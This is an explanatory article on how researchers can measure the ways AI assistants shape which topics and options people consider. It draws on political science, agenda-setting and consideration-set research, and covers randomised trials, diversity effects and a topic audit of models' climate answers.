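# Measuring how AI assistants influence which topics and options people consider

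## What it means to influence what people consider

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions and gives advice in ordinary conversation. It can influence people by arguing with them, by telling them false things, or by selecting which topics to mention, which options to list and which questions to ask. Selection can change what a person decides even when every sentence in the conversation is accurate. Political scientists, media researchers and marketing scholars have studied this kind of influence since the 1960s, in town councils, newspapers and shops, and many of the concepts researchers now apply to assistants come from that work.

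Suppose a woman tells an assistant that her 81-year-old mother has fallen twice this winter, is otherwise well, and now needs a care home. She asks how to choose one. The assistant asks which town she prefers, what the family can afford and whether her mother would want a private room. It then describes the main kinds of residential care and their typical costs, lists what to look for on a visit, and offers to draft questions for the managers. Everything it says is true, and it refuses nothing. But neither of them mentions that the mother might be able to stay in her own house, with grab rails, an alarm pendant and a carer who calls each morning. The assistant would have been just as helpful about that option if the daughter had asked, but she doesn't, and by the weekend she is visiting care homes.

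If the assistant had used persuasion, it would have argued that a care home suits the mother better than help in her own house. That argument names both options, so the daughter could weigh it and respond. Framing means choosing a description that makes an option seem better or worse. Life at home can fairly be described as "staying independent" or "being alone at night", and the choice affects how the daughter judges an option she already knows about. If the assistant had refused to advise on care decisions, she would have known that her question was unanswered and would probably have asked her mother's doctor. Anyone can check a false statement, such as a claim that no agency sends carers to people over eighty, but a fact-checker would find nothing to correct in the actual conversation.

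These borders are not perfectly sharp. A hurried reader may not notice whether the assistant wrote "here are three options", which is true, or "these are your only options", which would be false. The border with framing is even less clear, because treating the problem as one of choosing a home both describes the situation and excludes the alternative. The daughter supplied that description herself. Whether the assistant should have widened her question is a matter of judgement, separate from whether the answer affected her.

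If an assistant gives a user a list of care homes without mentioning home care, the omission may have no effect on what she considers. She may have already discussed home care with her brother and ruled it out. Her *consideration set*, meaning the options she weighs before deciding, depends on more than the assistant. The transcript records *exposure*, which is whether the assistant showed her a given option. It does not record *uptake*, which is whether she went on to consider that option, or *displacement*, which is the loss of something she would otherwise have thought of. For example, she might have thought of home care herself if she hadn't been busy calling the homes on the list. To find out whether the assistant changed her consideration set, one has to compare it with what she would have considered under some *baseline*, such as using a search engine or no assistant.

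### Issues that never arise

Political scientists met this problem when they argued about who runs American cities. In *Who Governs?* (1961), Robert Dahl studied decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations in New Haven, Connecticut, to see whose preferences prevailed. Different people won in different areas, so he concluded that no single elite ruled the city. Scholars who took this approach became known as pluralists. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that studying decisions misses the power some people have to stop an issue before it reaches a decision.

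*Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) describes "nondecision-making" as the practice of limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. Its example is Springdale, a small town that two sociologists had studied. The school administrators there had real grievances, but they knew that rural values dominated the town, that it settled everything by unanimous vote, and that few professionals held leadership posts. So they kept quiet, and their complaints never came to a vote.

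The Springdale administrators knew what they wanted. Lukes (1974), in *Power*, thought Bachrach and Baratz's account was too narrow because it required a grievance that somebody actually holds. He argued that the most effective use of power is to keep grievances from forming, by shaping what people perceive and want until they accept their situation, for instance because they "can see or imagine no alternative to it". The daughter's case is closer to this description than to the administrators' case, since she had no complaint for anyone to suppress and no alternative came to mind.

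The comparison has limits, though. Lukes defined power as affecting someone against their interests, and he spoke only of influence where no interests conflict. Bachrach and Baratz held that power requires a threat of sanctions, which an assistant doesn't make. "Influence" is the safer word here because we can't tell from a transcript whether a care home is against the mother's interests.

Lukes did drop the requirement that power be exercised intentionally, which would rule out most of what assistants do. He argued that a drug company that markets a dangerous drug exercises power over the public even if its scientists did not know of the danger, because they could have taken steps to find out. On his account, cigarette companies did not exercise that power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. Probably no one at an AI company decided that answers about care homes should leave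 out home care, but someone there could put the daughter's question to the model a thousand times and count how many answers leave it out.

### News agendas and shortlists

Media researchers reached a similar idea by considering the audience. Bernard Cohen wrote in *The Press and Foreign Policy* (1963) that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is very good at telling them what to think about. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested this during the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the key issues, and compared the answers with how much coverage each issue got in the news sources those voters used. The two rankings matched almost perfectly.

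In 1972, McCombs and Shaw named the effect *agenda-setting*, meaning influence over which issues people think about, as distinct from what they think about them. Agenda-setting changes a topic's *salience*, which covers both how often and how prominently the topic appears in the news and how readily it comes to mind. Their evidence was a correlation from one town in one campaign. It fits the claim that newspapers set voters' priorities, but they would have found much the same correlation if editors had followed their readers' priorities, or if both had responded to events.

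Marketing scholars were interested in single purchases, and their concept is the consideration set. Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) summarise this literature in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*. In their account, Howard and Sheth (1969) described choice as a process in stages, in which a buyer first forms a small set from all the brands on sale and then chooses from within it. A brand outside the set can't be chosen, however good it is. Hauser and Wernerfelt (1990) explained that the sets stay small because bringing options to mind and evaluating them takes effort, and at some point one more isn't worth it.

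An invented example shows how quickly that point comes. Suppose the quality of options ranges evenly from 0 to 10, and a buyer can't tell how good one is without looking into it. The best of two will score 6.7 on average, the best of three 7.5, and the best of four 8. If the time and effort of looking into one more option is equivalent to losing 0.6 points, it is sensible for her to stop at three, because the third adds about 0.8 and the fourth only 0.5. Now suppose an assistant gives her a list of three. The list makes those three easier to examine but doesn't make other options easier to find, so she has good reason to stop at the end of it. Stopping there hurts her only if a missing option would have suited her unusually well, and she can't tell from the list whether one would have.

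Which options come to mind also depends on cues in the situation. Prakash Nedungadi's 1990 paper on the subject is subtitled "Influencing Choice without Altering Brand Evaluations", which roughly describes what happened to the daughter. Her opinion of home care is the same after the conversation, but she is less likely to choose it.

Researchers who study agenda-setting look for shifts in averages, because an issue can be more or less salient across a whole population. Consideration sets need a different measure because they belong to individuals, and an option is either in a person's set or not. Studies of assistants need both concepts because some concern topics in public debate and others concern products, treatments or plans.

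### Measuring what did not happen

Power is arguably more effective the less people perceive it, as Lukes (2012) wrote in a later summary of the debate, and this also makes it hard to study. The pluralists thought this difficulty was fatal. Nelson Polsby wrote in 1963 that for every event there must be an infinity of alternatives that did not occur, so researchers have to choose which of these non-events deserve attention. If they choose outcomes that people in the community wanted and openly pursued, the ordinary study of decisions has a fair chance of detecting them. If outside observers draw up the list, their own preoccupations will shape the findings. Much the same objection applies to assistants. The answer about care homes left out home care, but it also left out moving the mother to Portugal or on to a houseboat, and anyone who counts only the first as an omission has to explain why.

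Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, wrote that nobody had done empirical research explicitly on nondecisions, not even the scholars who introduced the notion. He argued that the data were hard to gather or "wholly unobtainable", and that any data researchers could collect would not support sensible conclusions. Lukes reports that Wolfinger also raised a logical problem. If people don't behave as a theory predicts they would when left to themselves, either someone exercised power over them or the theory is wrong, and Wolfinger saw no way to tell which.

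Bachrach and Baratz had anticipated part of this. They conceded that a nondecision is invisible, but argued that an observer can still find the latent issue, as in the school administrators' private complaints, and the rules and habits that keep it latent. Lukes replied more generally that the difficulty of showing that someone exercised power does not prove that no one did. Every claim about power, Dahl's included, also implies something about what people would otherwise have done. This is easy to miss in open conflict, because the losing side has already said what it wanted. Where there is no conflict, the researcher also has to give grounds for expecting that people would have thought or acted differently, and identify the mechanism that prevented it.

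In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which Lukes held up as a model, Matthew Crenson investigated why many American cities had failed to make a political issue of their dirty air. He first showed that neither pollution levels nor social make-up could fully account for the differences between cities. He then compared two neighbouring cities in Indiana with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago took action in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. Gary was a one-company town built by US Steel, with a strong party organisation, whereas East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party. According to Crenson, US Steel kept the issue from coming up for years, mostly without doing anything, because people anticipated how it might react. One activist recalled that company executives would nod and agree that air pollution was terrible, but never act one way or the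 other.

The two cities differed in their political parties as well as their employers, so Crenson turned to interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Pollution was less likely to become a prominent issue where industry had a reputation for power, and where industry stayed silent about it. He also found a kind of crowding out, in which people tended to ignore dirty air in cities where business and industrial development was a local concern.

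East Chicago thus served as a counterfactual for Gary. The evidence is still correlational, and Lukes admitted that the case was favourable, since hardly anybody disputes that people would rather not be poisoned, at least if they can have clean air without losing their jobs. Few of the options an assistant might leave out are so clearly what the user would want.

In *Experimental Demonstrations of the “Not-So-Minimal” Consequences of Television News Programs*, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) ran two experiments in which volunteers watched recordings of network evening news over several days. The researchers had edited the broadcasts, without the viewers' knowledge, so that some groups saw more stories about a particular national problem than others did. In both experiments, the programmes strongly affected which problems viewers considered important. Because the researchers assigned viewers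 to versions at random, the effect can't be explained by the news following its audience's concerns, which was a possible explanation for the Chapel Hill results.

The second result, which is less well known but more relevant to assistants, is that viewers gave more weight to problems the news had featured prominently when they judged the president's performance. So salience can change the standards people use to evaluate an option as well as which options they evaluate. An answer that dwells on night-time falls gives the daughter a standard by which home care will do badly if she ever considers it. Iyengar and Kinder also reported in *News That Matters*, their book on this line of experiments, that issues the news ignores lose credibility with viewers.

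Laboratory results may not hold elsewhere, because people at home can change the channel or leave the room instead of watching what an experimenter gives them. Bartels (1993), in *Messages Received*, judged that laboratory work had so far given the most convincing demonstrations of media effects but was weak on this point. Random assignment is hard to arrange in the field. King (2019), in lecture slides on his own attempt, listed the obstacles: researchers usually can't randomise what the media publish, outlets compete for readers and so adapt to them, and a single news story may reach every potential subject at once, leaving no comparison group.

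King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, recruited 48 mostly small American media outlets for an experiment that ran between 2014 and 2016. Groups of these outlets agreed to write and publish articles on subjects the researchers had approved, on dates the researchers picked at random. The researchers then compared the volume of Twitter posts in weeks with the extra articles and weeks without them. Discussion in each broad policy area rose by about 62.7 per cent of a day's volume, or 13,166 additional posts over the treatment week, with similar effects across subgroups of the population.

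The percentage compares a week's worth of extra posts with one ordinary day. Compared with seven ordinary days, the increase is about 9 per cent, which is still a lot for a few articles in mostly small outlets. The study also measured only public posts, and people can think about a subject without posting about it, or post about it without giving it much thought. But it showed, outside the laboratory, that choosing to publish on one subject rather than another changes what a country talks about. Wolfinger's complaint that the data are unobtainable does not apply to this kind of influence if researchers can vary the content and observe the people.

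### What a conversational system adds

McCombs and Shaw could count newspaper stories because a newspaper prints the same front page for all its readers and libraries keep copies. The assistant's answer went only to the daughter, and someone who phrased the question differently, or asked it again an hour later, might have received a different one. Citizens of Gary could in principle compare their city with East Chicago and ask why air pollution was on the agenda there. Users of an assistant rarely see one another's answers, so they are unlikely to notice a pattern in what is missing.

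There may still be a pattern, because one model serves many people. If it tends to leave home care out of answers about care homes, it does so in thousands of conversations that look unrelated. Malthouse and colleagues compare this with earlier ways of presenting options to buyers. A supermarket manager stocks shelves from a known catalogue, a search engine ranks pages that already exist, and an online shop's recommender system picks from an inventory. In each case an outsider can in principle establish what was available and see what was left out. A language model that answers from memory generates its list when asked, and the items and their order can both vary when someone repeats the request. They call the result a *generated set*. Since there is no catalogue to inspect, an auditor has to ask many times, treat the answers as a sample, and get the list of what could have appeared from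 another source. This again raises Polsby's question of who draws up that list.

Unlike a newspaper, an assistant can also ask questions. Its questions about the user's needs and preferences, called *elicitation*, can influence what the user considers, even though they look like the most neutral part of a conversation because the user supplies all the content. The three questions the daughter answered, about the town, the budget and the private room, all took the move for granted, and each answer led further into the details of the move. If the assistant had asked how her mother manages at home now, the daughter might have raised the alternative herself. Such questions affect what the user says as well as what the assistant replies, so an audit of only the final recommendations will miss part of the influence.

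Conversation also makes an assistant's omissions easier to undo than those of a newspaper or television programme, for people who think to ask what was left out. The daughter can ask this at any time, and the reply would very likely include home care. How many people do ask is an empirical question, and those who know least about their options have the most to gain from asking.

The company that runs an assistant avoids most of the obstacles on King's list. It can randomly give users different versions of an answer, and because each conversation is private, users are unlikely to see each other's versions. Outside researchers don't have that access. They can question the model as often as they like, or recruit volunteers and watch them use it, but they see everyday conversations only if the company or the users share them.

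## Defining the effect as a comparison with what would have happened otherwise

Without help, the daughter might have considered a care home and a carer who visits her mother each morning. After talking to the assistant, she considers a care home, a nursing home and a sheltered flat. The assistant's effect on her is the difference between these two lists. Statisticians call the lists *potential outcomes* because each is what would happen under one condition, and only one of the conditions can occur.

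Write Cᵢ(a) for the set of options that user i considers if she uses assistant a, and Cᵢ(b) for the set that the same user considers, at the same moment, under baseline b. For the daughter, Cᵢ(a) = {care home, nursing home, sheltered flat} and Cᵢ(b) = {care home, home care}. Researchers can derive four measures from these sets:

- *Additions* are the options in Cᵢ(a) that are not in Cᵢ(b). She gains two, the nursing home and the sheltered flat.
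- *Displacement* covers the options in Cᵢ(b) that are not in Cᵢ(a). She loses one, home care.
- *Change in breadth* is |Cᵢ(a)| − |Cᵢ(b)|, where the bars mean "the number of options in". Hers is 3 − 2 = 1, which always equals additions minus displacement.
- *Change in the share of users who consider item k* is pₖ(a) − pₖ(b), where pₖ(a) is the fraction of all users whose set would contain k if they used the assistant, and pₖ(b) is the same fraction under the baseline.

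The numbers depend on how finely a researcher divides the options. Someone who counts care homes and nursing homes as one option will find that the daughter gained one option, lost one and considers the same number as before. Researchers should therefore decide on the list of options, and when to record what people are considering, before collecting any data.

Two economic models show why more breadth should not be assumed to be better. In *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) model a shopping platform that sells a high-quality product A and a low-quality product C, while a mid-quality product B is sold elsewhere. Shoppers without AI compare A with C. An assistant that ranks products correctly recommends to each shopper the two best for them. For some shoppers these are A and B, so they still compare two products, but B replaces C. Shoppers in this model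 give too much weight to whichever attribute stands out, and A's high price stands out more next to B. Some who would have bought A therefore switch to B and end up worse off, even though A is still on their list and has become cheaper. Shoppers as a group still gain.

A shorter list can also be better. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria, 2026) models a user who spends effort both describing her preferences and looking through recommendations. The best number of recommendations depends on how much effort each takes. Someone who has explained precisely what she needs may be well served by very few options.

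### What random assignment recovers

The daughter can't both use the assistant and not use it, so nobody can observe both Cᵢ(a) and Cᵢ(b). Asking her before the conversation what she has in mind gives only a partial answer, because without the assistant she might have thought of more by the weekend. Her eventual choice is even less informative. If she picks a care home, she may have considered home care and rejected it, or she may never have thought of it.

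Kops and Tsakas (2026) prove a related result in *Choice via AI*. When an AI recommends one option from a menu, but may overlook some options on the menu or consider others that aren't on it, several preference rankings can fit the same recommendations. In one example with three options, the recommendations show that the AI ranks x above y, but not where it ranks z.

With random assignment, researchers cannot learn the effect on any one person, but they can estimate averages across people. Suppose they recruit 2,000 people who are choosing care for a parent, and toss a coin to decide whether each person gets the assistant or the baseline. Because the coin toss doesn't depend on how much people know about home care or how worried they are, the two groups will be alike in such respects, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. Average breadth in the assisted group then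 estimates what the average would have been if everyone had used the assistant, and average breadth in the other group estimates what it would have been if everyone had used the baseline. The same method works for the share of people who consider home care.

Without random assignment, the people who turn to an assistant may be the ones who know least about care, or the ones who research everything. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such experiments, describes random assignment as the only credible way to estimate the effect of making AI available. That is a little strong, and the document itself accepts the best available quasi-experiment where randomisation isn't feasible.

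Additions and displacement are harder to measure, because they require both lists for the same person. If 30 per cent of the baseline group and 39.5 per cent of the assisted group consider home care, gains exceed losses by 9.5 percentage points. Perhaps 9.5 per cent of people gained the option and nobody lost it. But the results would look the same if everyone who would have considered home care unaided lost the option, and a different 39.5 per cent of people gained it. To narrow that range, researchers need to look at the steps by which an assistant changes what people consider.

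### Exposure, uptake and displacement

Exposure, uptake and displacement together determine how an assistant changes the share of people who consider an option.

Imagine 2,000 users, of whom 600 (30 per cent) already have home care in mind. Each of the other 1,400 has a 40 per cent chance of starting to consider it if the assistant shows it, and won't think of it otherwise. Among users who already had it in mind, 30 per cent stop considering it if the assistant leaves it out, and none do if the assistant shows it. The table compares an assistant that shows home care to half its users with one that shows it to one in twenty.

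| | Shown to 50% | Shown to 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Had it in mind at the start | 600 | 600 |
| Dropped it when the assistant left it out | −90 | −171 |
| Took it up when the assistant showed it | +280 | +28 |
| Consider it afterwards | 790 (39.5%) | 457 (22.9%) |

One assistant raises the share of people who consider home care above the unaided 30 per cent, and the other lowers it.

If the assistant shows the option to a fraction e of users, regardless of what they already have in mind, the share who end up considering it is 0.3 × [1 − 0.3(1 − e)] + 0.7 × 0.4e = 0.21 + 0.37e. This share is below 30 per cent whenever e is below about 24 per cent. An assistant can therefore mention home care to one user in five and still reduce the number of people who consider it. An auditor who counted mentions in transcripts would find that 20 per cent of users were shown the option, but would not detect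 the reduction.

The 0.37 is the average effect of showing the option to a user instead of leaving it out. Of this, 0.28 comes from uptake and 0.09 from people who would otherwise have dropped the option. Researchers could estimate the total without knowing any of these rates. They would randomly assign users to the two assistants, then divide the 16.65-point difference in consideration by the 45-point difference in exposure. The estimate is valid only if the assistants differ in nothing else that affects whether people consider home care.

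The same division helps when some people in the assisted group never open the assistant, which dilutes the measured effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting the effect of assignment as the main result and the effect on people who complied with their assignment as a check.

To separate uptake from displacement, researchers also have to ask people before the conversation what they have in mind. This question may prompt people to think harder, so the best safeguard is probably to ask only a random half of the participants and check whether the other half behave differently.

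The example also assumes that exposure doesn't depend on what the user already has in mind. In real conversations, people who are thinking of home care may well bring it up, and the assistant will then discuss it. If all 600 of them brought it up and the assistant showed it to only 5 per cent of the others, 31.4 per cent would end up considering it, rather than 22.9 per cent. Displacement is a danger mainly for ideas that people aren't strongly attached to and don't mention.

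There is little evidence on these steps from everyday use. *From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) matched volunteers' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to records of their web browsing. When the assistant recommended a brand to people who had shown no recent interest in it online, 7.2 per cent searched for the brand on Google in the following week, compared with 2.9 per cent in equivalent weeks before the conversation, a rise of 4.3 percentage points. Visits to the brand's own site rose by 2.4 points. When the assistant only mentioned a brand in passing, searches rose by 1.8 points.

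Someone who searches for a brand by name is presumably considering it, though a search isn't quite uptake. The main worry is that these people were about to shop anyway. To test this, Iannelli and Ai looked at searches for rival brands that the same answers did not name, and those rose by only 0.6 points. The study is still observational, and a person may have become interested in a particular brand during the conversation for other reasons. Both researchers work for Scrunch AI, which runs the panel, and they don't disclose the panel's size.

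The recommendations may have displaced some rivals even though the rivals' figures stayed flat. Those figures are compared with the same people's behaviour two to four weeks earlier, when many of them may not have been shopping for that kind of product. Without the assistant, they might have searched for several of those rivals once they started shopping, and the figures would have risen.

### What each baseline can answer

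The unaided 30 per cent is one of several possible baselines, and a finding means little until the researcher names the one used. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests writing every claim as a sentence that states the population, the condition, the size of the effect, the outcome, the alternative and the period. For example, a researcher might write that among people choosing care for a parent, assignment to the assistant raised the share who considered home care by 9.5 points, compared with no assistant, on the day of the conversation.

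| Baseline | Question it answers | Question it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No assistant | Does the assistant change what people would think of by themselves? | Would the tool or adviser they normally use have done the same? |
| Search engine | What changes when people ask an assistant instead of searching? | Do both leave people with fewer options than unaided thought? |
| Another model | Does it matter which assistant people use? | Do both assistants leave out the same things? |
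| Base model | What did post-training change in the model's answers? | What do users consider, and were the lost topics worth having? |
| Same model, one instruction changed | Does this instruction change what people consider? | What does the rest of the system do? |

Comparing two models can be especially misleading if they share a tendency. In the invented population, two assistants that each show home care to 5 per cent of users would look identical, even though each lowers the share who consider it to 7 points below the unaided level. Comparing one of them with an assistant that shows home care to 50 per cent of users would reveal a gap of nearly 17 points, but not that the unaided level lies between the two results.

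Without an assistant, many people would use a search engine, but search engines now include AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, raises this problem for experiments on whether AI helps people with dangerous tasks. Some researchers restrict the comparison group to online resources from 2023, which keeps AI out but compares the assistant with an internet that people no longer use. Participants in the no-assistant group may also consult an assistant at home. If a fifth of them did, and it affected them as much as it affected the assistant group, a true effect of 9.5 points would be measured as 7.6.

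Hardly anyone asks a base model for advice, so comparing an assistant with one reveals more about the assistant's answers than about its effect on people. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) used this comparison in *Narrowing the Horizon* to study which climate solutions models mention, because researchers can give a model identical prompts before and after post-training. They consider the base model a cautious baseline because it is already a compressed version of what people have written, but they accept that it can't show whether the topics it produces are sound.

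A post-trained model can cover fewer topics than its base model and still lead a user to consider more topics than she would have without it. If post-training cuts the number of topics in a model's answers from forty to thirty, someone who would have thought of three by herself may still consider five after using the model.

Comparing an assistant with people's own thinking sets a less demanding standard than comparing it with full variety. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) compared the choices of people and of AI agents with random picks from the same options, 150 films in one case. The people's choices were less diverse than the random picks. Measuring an assistant against random picks would therefore attribute to it some narrowing that people do without help.

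A company can see the effect of an instruction most clearly by changing only that instruction. For example, it could tell the assistants of half its users to mention ways of staying at home whenever someone asks about care homes. It would have to keep the same version of the model throughout, because an update midway could change the answers for unrelated reasons. The result would help the company decide whether to keep the instruction, but it wouldn't show whether people are better informed than they would be without the assistant.

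### Individual and collective breadth

Each of these comparisons can show an improvement for every user even though the group considers fewer distinct options. Three people who think alone might consider {a, b}, {c, d} and {e, f}. With an assistant, all three might consider {a, b, c}. Each person then considers three options instead of two, but the group considers three in total instead of six.

People now consider one more option on average, so a researcher who measured only that would conclude that the assistant broadens people's thinking. But everybody now considers options a, b and c, and nobody considers d, e or f, whereas one person in three considered each of the six before. To notice the loss, the researcher has to measure the share of people who consider each option and have d, e and f on the list of options to look for.

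The loss may not matter to any of the three if each is choosing care for a different parent. It matters more when people pool their ideas, as scientists do when looking for explanations and citizens do when debating a policy. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) argues from research on group problem-solving that groups need a stock of candidate solutions that people came up with independently, and that they lose it if everyone converges too early.

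Several studies have found that people did better with help from AI but became more alike in what they produced or chose. According to *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that model-generated ideas made people's stories more novel and useful but also more similar. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that Riedl and Bogert (2024) found a similar pattern among 52,000 chess players. Feedback from AI analysis tools improved the players' results, but the players converged on similar opening moves.

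Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, work out how such narrowing grows as more people use the same assistant. They define a group's diversity as the average dissimilarity between two pieces of work picked at random. If a fraction x of people use the assistant, both pieces come from unassisted people with probability (1 − x)², both from assisted people with probability x², and one from each with probability 2x(1 − x). Writing D(u,u), D(a,a) and D(u,a) for the average dissimilarity in these three cases, the group's diversity is

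(1 − x)² D(u,u) + x² D(a,a) + 2x(1 − x) D(u,a).

Average quality changes in proportion to x, the share of people using the assistant, but diversity does not, so scaling up the results of a small trial can understate the loss of diversity. Suppose D(u,u) and D(u,a) are both 1 and D(a,a) is 0.6, so that assisted work is more alike only when compared with other assisted work. The formula then reduces to 1 − 0.4x². The group loses 0.4 per cent of its diversity if a tenth of the population uses the assistant in a trial, and 40 per cent if everybody does. Full adoption therefore multiplies the trial's quality gain by ten and its loss of diversity by a hundred.

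Nguyen and colleagues also collected scientific hypotheses and very short stories under eleven arrangements, with 50 of each per arrangement. Diversity generally fell as adoption rose, and it fell fastest where people were assumed to copy the AI's answer. Where the AI offered ideas and people wrote the final version, full adoption produced more diverse hypotheses than people working alone, and slightly less diverse stories. Replacing the single model with a mixture of five models and many personas raised diversity in most arrangements. So the narrowing depends partly on how people use the assistant and on how varied its suggestions are.

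### Effects between users and between sessions

That study simulated adoption rates by mixing assisted and unassisted work in different proportions, so nobody in it reacted to anyone else's use of the assistant. The notation Cᵢ(a) relies on a similar simplification, that what the daughter considers depends only on her own condition. But if her brother asks an assistant and it mentions home care, he may tell her about it, and she will consider it even if she is in the no-assistant group. Statisticians call this *interference*.

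This interference makes the two groups more alike, so a trial will usually understate the assistant's effect. It can also produce results that would not appear among people acting separately. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* acknowledges that the writers in its experiment worked independently, whereas people who talk to each other may conform or inspire one another. Markets also create interference. In the model by Guo and colleagues, sellers set their prices in anticipation of what the assistant will recommend, but a trial with a few hundred shoppers would not change prices.

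Researchers can randomise whole families, workplaces or towns, so that people who talk to each other are in the same condition. This makes the estimate less precise, because a thousand people in twenty towns provide much less independent information than a thousand strangers. If people in different towns also influence each other, researchers can randomise time periods instead, as King and colleagues did with their news articles.

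Randomising over time can lead to *carry-over*, where one session affects what a person considers in a later one. Researchers often prefer to have each participant do a task both with and without an assistant, because this removes differences between people from the comparison. But someone who learned about home care from the assistant on Monday will still know about it on Tuesday, when she does the task unaided as the baseline. In a drug trial, researchers can wait for the drug to leave the body, but they can't make her forget an option. They can randomise the order and compare only the first sessions, but this discards half the data.

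Carry-over can also be part of the effect researchers want to measure. Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Zhou and colleagues (2026) in which people's output remained homogeneous after they lost access to AI. If habits of thought persist like this, a test that ends with the conversation will miss some of the influence. Carry-over also makes "no assistant" harder to define. If someone has used an assistant daily for two years, a session without it shows what she considers after it is taken away, which may differ from what she would have considered if she had never had it.

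## Auditing which topics appear in a model's answers

In a *topic audit*, a researcher asks a model one question many times, in many wordings, and counts how often each topic comes up. This measures exposure and requires only access to the model. Measuring uptake requires an experiment, and a randomised trial needs hundreds of users.

The climate study by Peter and colleagues covers the whole procedure, from writing the prompts to estimating how post-training changed the frequency of each topic. It uses base models as its baseline.

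### From prompts to topics

A single prompt is a poor basis for an audit because a small change in wording can change the answer. Peter and colleagues therefore wrote 64 versions of one request. They combined four adjectives ("best", "most efficient", "most promising", "recommended") with four nouns ("approach", "action", "pathway", "solution") and four goals, such as surviving climate change or resolving the climate crisis. One version was "In a sentence, describe the most promising concrete pathway to resolve the climate crisis." They left words like "best" vague on purpose to see which interpretation the models' answers would reflect.

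Because a language model chooses each word partly at random, the researchers collected 50 answers to each prompt from each of 29 model variants, or 92,800 answers in all. Most variants came from eight families of openly available models, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen. In each family, the researchers tested a small base model, its post-trained version, and a larger post-trained model. They also tested four fast, cheap commercial models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick) and ClimateGPT, a model specialised in climate questions. Their published list includes only 28 models, with no large version of Gemma 3, but there must have been 29 to produce 92,800 answers.

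Next, to turn sentences into countable items, the researchers had a model judge, GPT-5-mini, list the key terms in each answer, each one to four words long. To check the judge, they annotated 195 answers by hand. Its *recall*, the share of terms on the human list that it found, was 94 per cent. Its F1 score, which combines recall with *precision* (the share of the judge's terms that were also on the human list), was 0.84. These figures imply a precision of about 76 per cent, so roughly a quarter of the judge's terms had no match. In an audit of omissions, extra terms are a less serious error than missed ones, because a term the judge misses looks like one the model left out. Llama 3.1 70B, the alternative judge, found only 70 per cent of the human terms. The matching was fairly lenient, since it accepted terms that were only loosely similar in spelling.

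The judge produced 95,568 different keywords, too many to compare one by one. The researchers took 12,000 at random and converted each into an *embedding*, a list of numbers placed so that phrases with similar meanings lie close together. Software grouped nearby phrases, and the researchers merged, split and named the groups by hand until they had 48 topics. They then compared each remaining keyword with its 20 nearest labelled neighbours and assigned it a topic if at least 30 per cent of those neighbours belonged to it. This placed 97.5 per cent of the keywords. When the researchers labelled about ten keywords per topic by hand, without seeing the software's labels, the two matched 88 or 89 per cent of the time (they give both figures). Many disagreements were matters of judgement, such as whether "buy less plastic" belonged under degrowth, as the software had it, or individual action, as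 the human annotator did.

Because the 48 topics come from the models' answers, the researchers didn't have to decide in advance what counts as a climate solution. The drawback is that the list can't include a solution no model mentioned. This kind of audit can show that one model mentions a topic less than another does, but the auditor needs an independent reference set to find topics that all the models omit.

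How the topics are defined also affects what a result means. "Alternative economic system" includes the keywords "green finance" and "basic income", which have little in common politically. If the topic appears less often, that could mean that models stopped proposing to replace capitalism, or that they stopped mentioning green bonds.

### From counts to an estimated effect

Peter and colleagues first measured how varied the answers were overall. For each model and prompt, they pooled the keywords from all 50 answers and calculated the *semantic spread*, which is the average distance in meaning between two keywords:

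σ = [2 / K(K − 1)] × Σ d(wᵢ, wⱼ)

Here K is the number of keywords, d(wᵢ, wⱼ) is the distance between the embeddings of keywords i and j, and the sum covers every pair once. Repeated keywords stay in the list, so a model that repeats itself gets a lower score than one that uses the same vocabulary without repetition. For example, if the distance between "solar power" and "carbon tax" is 0.6, the list {solar power, solar power, carbon tax} has three pairs with distances 0, 0.6 and 0.6, so its spread is 0.4.

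Spread can fall because a model has dropped nonsense or because it has dropped a serious proposal. To find out which topics changed, the researchers fitted a separate statistical model for each one. If yᵢ is the number of answers out of 50 that mention the topic, for one combination of language model and prompt, then

yᵢ ~ Binomial(50, pᵢ)

logit(pᵢ) = α + β₁ × (post-trained) + β₂ × (large post-trained) + γ(family) + δ(prompt)

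The first line treats each answer as a weighted coin toss with probability pᵢ of mentioning the topic. In the second, logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). Here α sets the level for base models, and β₁ and β₂ are the shifts for the small and large post-trained versions. The last two terms account for families and wordings that make a topic more likely to appear whatever the training. Statisticians call this a *mixed* model because it combines shifts that apply everywhere with adjustments that vary by family and prompt.

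The equation gives each family its own starting level but applies the same shift to all of them, which is a strong assumption with only eight families. If post-training raised a topic sharply in five families and hardly at all in three, the model would estimate one average shift and probably understate the uncertainty about a ninth family, even with thousands of answers per family.

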